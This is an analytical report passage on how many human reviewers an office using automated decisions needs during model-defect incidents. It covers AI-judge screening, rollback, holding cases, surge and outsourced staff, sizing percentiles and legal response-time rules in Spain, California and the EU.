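Lykouris and Weng reserve one priority slot at the front of the review queue. When the system is unsure which decision is right for a type of post, it puts one such post in the slot if the slot is empty. A review office could use a similar slot to investigate a new kind of error, which would occupy at most one reviewer.

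When there are many types of post, counting only posts of the same type understates the delay, and counting every post is misleading because some take much less time to review. Lykouris and Weng therefore group types that take a similar time to review. Their model assumes that reviewers are always right and that a provisional decision is acceptable while a case waits. The second assumption is more reasonable for a platform, which can restore a post within seconds, than for a benefits office, where a wrongly refused payment may leave someone unable to pay the rent before the case is reviewed.

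### Screening with a second model

A second AI model can check work before people see it. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) studies a process in which AI workers produce drafts and a person must approve each one. An AI judge can screen the drafts first and send those it rejects back for another attempt.

In one example, 30% of drafts are wrong, and the judge rejects 10% of the correct drafts and passes 20% of the wrong ones. It passes 69% of all drafts, and 91% of those are correct, compared with 70% without screening. Each finished task then needs about 1.1 human reviews instead of 1.4, but about 1.6 drafts instead of 1.4, because the judge rejects some correct ones.

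The best amount of screening depends on what is in short supply. With five AI workers, the example gives these results:

| Human reviewers | Best use of the judge |
|---|---|
| Up to about 6 | Screen every draft |
| About 6 to 7 | Use the judge fully and send the remaining drafts straight to people |
| About 7 to 10 | Screen less, even if the judge has spare time |
| 10 or more | Do not screen |

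In the third row, the AI workers are the bottleneck, and redoing good drafts takes time away from new tasks. During an incident, human reviewers are usually the bottleneck, which favours full screening and a stricter judge. In a second example, 95% of the drafts that a strict judge passes are correct, compared with 85% for a lenient one.

A model defect undermines this conclusion. Lin and Zhang assume that each new attempt has the same independent chance of success, but a model that misreads a rule will probably misread it again. A task that fails every time would go through five drafts on average before the judge passed one by mistake. The reviewer would then send it back, and the cycle would start again. The judge may also share the defect. Kim and colleagues found that marking models marked errors too leniently when they would have made the same errors themselves.

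In an extension of the model, a reviewer's comments make the next attempt more likely to succeed, and a task that fails human review a second time leaves the system. An office cannot drop a benefit claim, so after two failed reviews it should have a person decide the case from scratch.

### Capping review time

Reviewers who face a long queue may hurry. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes a fixed limit on the total time an institution's reviewers spend on reviews, such as 100 hours a week. Each item gets the time it needs, and unfinished work carries over to the next week. The paper cites evidence that patent examiners who had fewer hours per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid.

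The cap protects reviewers but does not shorten the queue. Naito proves that the backlog can grow by no more than the total by which admitted work exceeds the cap. In the example incident, that excess is 80 reviewer-hours, the same 480 items as before. An institution therefore has to control admissions as well.

Naito suggests an allowance for each submitter and a slower route for unusually long or numerous submissions. Naito distinguishes the right to submit something from a right to have it processed immediately, and everyone who waits keeps their original filing date. A benefits office could apply the filing-date rule by paying delayed claims from the day they arrived. Admission limits may be hard to defend in law, though. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a limit on the number of claims in each application, but it withdrew the limit in 2009 after a court challenge.

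The proposal is theoretical, and Naito has not calibrated it with data from a real institution. It is meant for courts, patent offices and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions easy to produce. The example office's escalations come from its own software, which it can control directly. Its contacts come from people entitled to challenge a decision, and limiting those contacts could leave errors uncorrected.

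### Stopping, holding or grouping the work

An office can also act on the cause of the surge by rolling back to the previous version of the model or its rules. Wang and Rachev put the delay between detecting a fault and deploying a repaired model at hours to weeks, but an office that has kept the old version may be able to restore it in minutes.

Rolling back quickly matters because each hour of the example incident adds a backlog that takes five hours to clear. If the office rolled back after one hour instead of four, the backlog would be 120 items and would clear in five hours. To clear the backlog from the full four-hour incident in the same time, the office would need 23 reviewers on duty instead of 16. The surge in escalations could set off an automatic alarm within a quarter of an hour, because the office normally receives about eight in ten minutes but receives 24 during the incident.

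Rollback does not help if the cause lies outside the model, such as a blackout, a faulty data feed or a change in the population. An office that rents its model from another company may not be able to restore the old version itself. Wrong decisions already issued would still need correcting after a rollback.

Holding cases means the software issues no decisions until someone fixes the fault. If the example office held everything for four hours, 9,600 cases would be waiting, and the repaired software would later escalate about 192 of them. If those 192 reached reviewers all at once, as after a provider outage, the queue would take eight hours to clear. Releasing the held cases gradually could avoid most of that queue.

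People may call while they wait. An average of 4,800 people would be waiting during those four hours. If 1.5% of them got in touch each hour, their calls and the normal contacts would occupy the whole team. Holding only the affected cases would avoid most of this, if the office could identify them. Holding cases is also unsuitable for urgent decisions such as card payments. Automatic refusals like those in SARC would limit the wait, but can also do harm.

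Grouping escalations that share a cause lets reviewers solve the problem once. Suppose one reviewer spends an hour finding the cause and working out a correction, and each of the 384 extra escalations then takes one minute instead of ten. The work falls from 64 reviewer-hours to about seven, and the backlog clears in about six hours. The office can also search for people who already received the same wrong decision and correct their cases before they call. This would reach the two thirds who would never have complained. But a mistaken correction would repeat one error across the whole group, so a second reviewer should check a sample before the office applies it. Where the law requires individual consideration, reviewers must still look at each case.

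The next table compares these responses for the defect that affects 240 cases an hour. The office starts each response when the incident begins, except rollback, which starts an hour later. Contacts follow wrong decisions immediately, and the figures exclude calls from people who are waiting.

| Response | Review work left at the end | Time to clear | Wrong decisions issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the threshold alone | 80 reviewer-hours | 20 hours | 576 |
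| Escalate nothing | 5 reviewer-hours | 1.3 hours | at least 960 |
| Roll back after an hour | 20 reviewer-hours | 5 hours | 144 |
| Hold every case | 32 reviewer-hours | 8 hours | 0 |
| Group the extra escalations | 23 reviewer-hours | 6 hours | 576 before corrections |

The escalation threshold is the easiest control to change, but escalating nothing, which clears the queue fastest, also issues the most wrong decisions. Rolling back the model or holding cases avoids this problem because the faulty model stops deciding them. An office could hold the affected cases while it prepares a rollback, then group the escalations that have already arrived.

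Full manual fallback, in which people decide every case, is rarely realistic. As in a total outage, the example office would need 400 reviewers, and its 16 could decide at most 4% of the cases. Routine cases may take less time than escalated ones, but even at two minutes each, the office would need 80 reviewers. An office that plans to "go manual" will in practice hold most of its cases, so it should decide in advance which ones cannot wait.

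## Choosing the percentile and paying for it

Controls on inflow shrink a surge, but reviewers still have to handle the rest. The office must decide beforehand how many reviewers to have on duty and how many more it could call in. It can set the first number by picking a sizing percentile. An office sized for the 95th percentile has enough reviewers for all but the busiest 5% of hours.

In the example office, a normal hour brings 72 items on average and an incident hour brings 216. The 95th percentile is the number x for which:

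0.98 × chance that a normal hour brings x or fewer + 0.02 × chance that an incident hour does = 0.95

An incident hour rarely brings fewer than 170 items, so for a low x the second part is zero, and x must cover 0.95/0.98, or 96.9%, of normal hours. On a normal curve, that is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation is √72, or about 8.5, so x is about 88. For the 99th percentile, x must cover all the normal hours, which are 98% of the total, and half the incident hours, which are the other 2%. That makes x the median for an incident hour, about 216.

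| Sizing percentile | Items an hour | Offered load |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | 84 | 14 |
| 95th | 88 | 15 |
| 97th | 92 | 15 |
| 99th | 216 | 36 |
| 99.9th | 240 | 40 |

Sixteen reviewers can finish 96 items an hour, which covers the 97th percentile, but they can't keep up during any incident. Going from the 90th percentile to the 97th takes little more than one extra reviewer, but going from the 97th to the 99th takes about 21. Normal hours make up 98% of all hours here, so a percentile below the 98th sizes the team only for normal hours. An office that has never measured its own share of normal hours can't tell whether its chosen percentile includes incidents.

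These loads leave no margin for items that bunch together within the hour. A more careful method is to choose which arrival rate to cover, then apply Erlang C to that rate. Meeting the ten-minute target takes 14 reviewers at the normal rate and 38 at the incident rate. *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Demand Forecasts* sets out a formal version for meeting a service target with a chosen probability. Its method is to find a rough set of staffing levels that would meet the requirement, then solve a limited number of ordinary staffing problems with known arrival rates.

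Whether the percentile is taken over hours, days or items matters as much as the percentile itself. Incidents take up 2% of hours, but those hours fall on one working day in 20 and bring in nearly 6% of all items. A manager who ranks days by their busiest hour will reach incident levels just above the 95th percentile. Two offices that both size "for the 96th percentile" could differ by more than 20 reviewers if one counts hours and the other counts days.

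### What the records can miss

A year of 250 working days contains 2,500 working hours and 12 or 13 incidents. The 50 incident hours give the office much less information than 50 independent observations would, because the four hours of each incident share a cause.

Three months contain about three incidents on average. If incidents start at random, there is an 18% chance of seeing one or none. The 99th percentile of the recorded hours would then be no more than about 95 items instead of 216, and the manager would conclude that 16 reviewers were enough for 99% of hours. There is also a 10% chance of seeing six or more incidents, which would make them look about twice as common as they are. Even after three months with no incidents, the manager could not rule out a true rate of almost 12 a year by the usual 95% standard.

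Longer records give a better estimate, but only if the office stays the same. After a new model or a change of rules, old records describe a different system. Rare events are even harder to estimate, since something that happens on average once in five years has an 82% chance of not appearing in a given year.

Stress scenarios can fill some of this gap. The planner describes an event and works out how it would affect the queue, without first estimating how likely it is. The next table uses the backlog equation to do this for five events. The last column assumes the office wants to clear the backlog within ten working hours of the event.

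| Scenario | Backlog with 16 reviewers | Time to clear | Reviewers needed to clear it in ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 escalations arrive at once after an outage | 96 | 4 hours | 14 |
| Both rates rise by half for ten hours | 120 | 5 hours | 15 |
| Both rates triple for four hours | 480 | 20 hours | 19 |
| Both rates triple for eight hours | 960 | 40 hours | 23 |
| Both rates rise fivefold for four hours | 1,056 | 44 hours | 26 |

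An office that can take a day to recover from the usual incident needs 19 reviewers, half as many as it would need to meet its ten-minute target throughout. If the incident lasts twice as long, the office needs only four more reviewers.

Planners choose scenarios by judgement and may pick events that resemble the last one. Waymo's checks at dark traffic lights had worked in small outages, so a scenario based on those outages would have raised no concern. Planners also can't tell from a scenario alone whether the extra reviewers are worth their cost, which depends on how often the event happens and how much harm a shortage does.

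### When extra capacity pays

The newsvendor rule, used earlier for call-centre staffing, can also set the sizing percentile. Let c be the cost of having one reviewer on duty for an hour, and b the harm done when an hour of review work goes undone. An extra reviewer costs c every hour but prevents harm only during a shortage, so the office should add reviewers until the chance of a shortage falls to c/b. The best sizing percentile is therefore 1 − c/b. If b is 20 times c, this gives the 95th percentile, and if b is 100 times c, the 99th. A manager who picks a percentile because it sounds prudent is still making an assumption about how much harm delay does relative to the cost of a reviewer.

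Reviewers who are needed only during incidents work in 2% of hours, so they are worth paying for only if avoiding an hour of shortage is worth more than 50 times (1/0.02) a reviewer's hourly cost. At $10 a review, as in the earlier threshold calculation, a reviewer who finishes six items an hour costs $60 an hour. An hour of shortage would therefore have to do more than $3,000 of harm, or $500 for each of the six delayed items. Delaying an insurance claim rarely does that much harm, though delaying an ambulance could.

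*A Method for Staffing Large Call Centers Based on Stochastic Fluid Models* (Harrison and Zeevi, 2004) extends the idea to call centres with several kinds of call and several groups of agents. Its method weighs staff costs against penalties for callers who abandon the queue. That suits a telephone line, but unfinished escalations carry over and delay people in later hours, so the one-hour sum misses most of the harm.

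The size of the error can be worked out from the waiting that one incident causes. With 16 reviewers, the backlog rises to 480 in four hours and falls to zero over the next 20. The area under that line is 960 item-hours of waiting during the incident and 4,800 afterwards. One more reviewer would cut waiting during the incident by only 48 item-hours. But the backlog would also be smaller when the incident ended and would clear in about 15 hours, saving about 1,330 more item-hours.

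An extra reviewer costs $12,000 over the 200 working hours between incidents. If the office counts only the waiting during the incident, an hour of one person's waiting must be worth at least $250 to justify the hire. If it also counts the waiting during the recovery, that threshold drops to about $9. Each further reviewer saves less waiting, as the next table shows.

| Standing reviewers | Waiting caused by one incident | Saved by each reviewer added since the row above | Value of an hour's wait at which they pay |
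|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12,672 item-hours | | |
| 16 | 5,760 | 3,456 | $3.50 |
| 18 | 3,456 | 1,152 | $10 |
| 20 | 2,304 | 576 | $21 |
| 24 | 1,152 | 288 | $42 |
| 36 | 0 | 96 | $125 |

If an hour's wait costs $15, the office should have about 18 reviewers, half the 36 it would need to prevent a backlog. The table leaves out the short random waits on normal days and any repeat contacts from people who are waiting. Repeat contacts make additional reviewers more valuable, and much more valuable where those contacts would otherwise keep the backlog from clearing.

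The estimated cost of an hour's wait depends on whose costs are included. The person waiting for a benefit bears most of these costs, while the office pays for the reviewers. An office that counts only its own costs, such as repeat calls and lost customers, will choose a smaller team than one that counts everyone's.

### Surge capacity

Surge reviewers cost much less than standing staff because the office pays them in full only when they work. Suppose on-call reviewers receive $3 an hour for being available and $90 an hour when they work. In the one-hour calculation, where the chance of needing the extra reviewer is 0.02, having one on call saves money if an hour of shortage costs more than $3/0.02 + $90, or $240, compared with $3,000 for standing staff.

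The benefit of adding reviewers depends on how soon they start. In the next table, 20 extra reviewers bring the total to 36 and stay until the backlog is gone.

| When the 20 start | Waiting caused by the incident | Surge hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 item-hours | 80 |
| After one hour | 470 | 77 |
| After two hours | 920 | 73 |
| After four hours, as the incident ends | 1,760 | 67 |
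| Never | 5,760 | 0 |

If the surge reviewers start after an hour, the office pays about $7,000 for their work and $12,000 for their availability between incidents. Twenty more standing reviewers would cost $240,000 over the same period. Even if the surge reviewers arrive only as the incident ends, they remove more than two thirds of the waiting, because most of it happens during the recovery.

They can't keep the wait under ten minutes, though, unless they are already close at hand. A team of 36 finishes 216 items an hour, so the wait stays under ten minutes only while the queue is shorter than 36 items. The queue reaches that length 18 minutes into the incident. An alarm based on the number of escalations may take most of those 18 minutes to go off, which leaves no time for anyone to travel to work.

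People with other duties in the same building can start soonest. They need training and the authority to decide cases, and their own work must be able to wait. The IRS uses identity-theft caseworkers to answer telephones in its busy season, when they also have cases to finish. Waymo's emergency response team is trained to deal with police and collisions and belongs to the American half of its remote staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Assistants without those specialist skills probably could not take over the team's calls at short notice.

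Overtime is slower but needs no retainer. If the incident ends at closing time and no new items arrive overnight, the 16 reviewers could clear the backlog by working two extra hours that evening and half an hour the next. This would cost $3,600 and clear the backlog about a day sooner than without overtime. Overtime would achieve less if tired reviewers slow down or make mistakes, as the evidence from hospitals suggests they might. It also doesn't help people who needed an answer during the incident.

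### Sending overflow to another firm

Co-sourcing means paying an outside firm for each overflow item. Koçağa and colleagues, whose threshold rule determines which calls go outside, also work out how many people to employ in-house when co-sourcing is available.

The answer depends on three costs: in-house staff for the length of an average call, the vendor's fee per call, and the harm done when a caller gives up. In-house staff are worthwhile only if they cost less per call than both the vendor's fee and an abandoned call. If they do, outsourcing is worthwhile only if the fee is less than the cost of an abandoned call.

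The recommended team size follows the square-root rule, with a multiple that depends on the three costs, callers' patience and the uncertainty about the arrival rate. Below the threshold for outsourcing calls, a caller will probably reach an agent soon at no extra cost. Above it, the risk of losing the caller outweighs the outsourcing fee. Unlike the team size, the threshold can be adjusted to the actual arrival rate.

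Koçağa and colleagues prove that this policy approaches the lowest possible cost as the call centre grows, if the uncertainty about the load is of the same order as the square root of the load. In the example office, an incident raises the load by 24, almost seven times the square root of 12, so the proof gives little assurance there. In their numerical tests, costs were generally within 0.1% of the minimum, even with more uncertainty than the proof allows. The vendor's fee was ten times the cost of in-house staff in most of these tests. Searching fully for the best policy could take hours of computing for a large system, while the rule took seconds.

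By the newsvendor calculation, a standing reviewer whom the example office needs only in incidents costs $500 for each item finished in them. A vendor with authority to decide cases is therefore cheaper than standing staff if it charges less than $500 an item. At $20 an item, sending the vendor all 480 excess items from an incident would cost $9,600.

This calculation assumes that the vendor can handle whatever it receives, as does the model by Koçağa and colleagues, which gives the vendor "ample capacity". The cost of that capacity depends on whether clients have incidents at the same time. Take the outside firm with ten client offices described earlier, and suppose each office needs 20 extra reviewers in an incident. If incidents are independent, the firm needs 40 reviewers, who would cost it about $100 per finished item if they had no other work. If one defect can hit all ten offices at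 once, the firm needs 200 reviewers and the cost rises to $500 an item, the same as each office would pay for its own standing staff. A vendor that still charges $20 has probably not reserved the capacity. Even if the clients use different models, a defect in an AI tool that the vendor's reviewers rely on could affect every client at once.

Overflow work is harder to staff than ordinary work even when the model is working properly. *Peakedness-based staffing for call center outsourcing* finds bursty arrivals in a call centre's data and proves that the difficulty they cause for co-sourcing vendors persists in large call centres. An office should ask which models a vendor's other clients use and how many reviewers the contract reserves before relying on that vendor. A vendor that reserves no reviewers is still useful for forecast errors and local shocks, but not for a defect in a widely used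 model.

### The business case for automation

Proposals to automate often compare average workloads. In the example office, at two minutes a case, deciding every case by hand would keep 80 people busy. Automation leaves enough work for 12, a reduction of 85%.

The peak changes this comparison because the manual office needs a much smaller reserve against model defects. If the automated office keeps enough standing staff to meet its ten-minute target during an incident, it needs 38 reviewers, and the reduction is only a little over half. If it employs 16 and keeps 22 on call, the total cost is about the same as for 18 full-time reviewers, and the reduction is nearly 80%, but the on-call reviewers would start too late to meet the target. These figures exclude the price of the software and the harm from its mistakes.

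If each case took a person ten minutes, the manual office would need over 400 people, and even a standing team of 38 reviewers would cut staffing by about 90%. Peak capacity can therefore determine whether automating quick decisions is worthwhile, but it matters much less for slow ones.

Spare capacity also matters when an office improves an existing system. Suppose a better model halves the normal escalation rate, so that the load falls from 12 to 8. With the usual square-root margin, the office could cut its team from 16 to 11. If a defect still sent the team 216 items an hour, the backlog after four hours would be 600 instead of 480, and clearing it would take 33 hours instead of 20. Counting all five posts as a saving leaves out the spare capacity that helped the office recover from incidents.

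### Response times set by law

Some organisations can't choose their own target. The state gazette published Spain's new customer-service law on 27 December 2025, and companies have six months from its entry into force to adapt, according to Cuatrecasas' *Publicación de la Ley de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela* (2025). The law covers large companies and basic services such as water, energy and transport, including those that outsource their customer service (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first.

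Companies must answer 95% of calls in under three minutes on average ("de media"). The same target applies to requests to speak to a person. Companies must not make an automated system the only way to get help or cut off a caller because the wait is long. The law requires adequate staffing but sets no number, and it lets companies adapt it as needs change. It also puts the burden of proof on the company.

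The articles that set the target don't specify an averaging period. The example office could therefore answer very few calls on time for a morning and still comply over a month or a year. Suppose all its contacts are calls. If reviewers take calls before escalations, Erlang-type formulas predict that about 70% of calls are answered within three minutes during an incident, and over 97% across the 200 working hours between incidents. With 16 reviewers, the office would meet a monthly target of 95% while its escalations waited for hours. A legal target for inbound contacts can shift the delay to people who don't know their cases are waiting.

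California's rule for driverless vehicles is stricter. Under the regulations announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), manufacturers must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

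The statute behind the rule, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires manufacturers to "equip and staff" the line so that calls are picked up within 30 seconds. It sets no average or permitted share of late calls. When calls arrive at random, no finite team can guarantee a 30-second pickup every time, but a small one can come close. During the San Francisco blackout, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times in about five hours. If each call took five minutes to handle, the calls would take up about half of one person's time. Three people dedicated to the line would leave about 1% of calls waiting longer than 30 seconds, and a fourth would reduce that to around one in 700. More calls would wait if they arrived in clusters.

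Keeping that team separate costs little, and it protects urgent calls from a surge of requests from the cars. The 30-second rule does not cover those requests. A company also cannot cover a staff shortage with untrained people, because the California DMV's newly adopted rules set training and licence requirements for remote assistants, for both test and commercially deployed vehicles.

The new reporting rules will cover only part of the next surge. Under the definition in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a company must report an immobilised car only if someone has to retrieve it or a human has to drive it. The company must also state whether several of its cars were immobilised at once, which would help identify shared failures. But more than 96% of Waymo's 1,593 stoppages in the blackout ended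 with the car driving on by itself, so most would not have to be reported.

The European Union's AI Act sets no general response time or staffing ratio for human oversight. Article 14, which did not yet apply in October 2026, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Even without a set response time, an office with a 20-hour backlog might struggle to show that its oversight was effective.

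When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, Article 14 requires at least two people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border work. Where this requirement applies, it roughly doubles the offered load.
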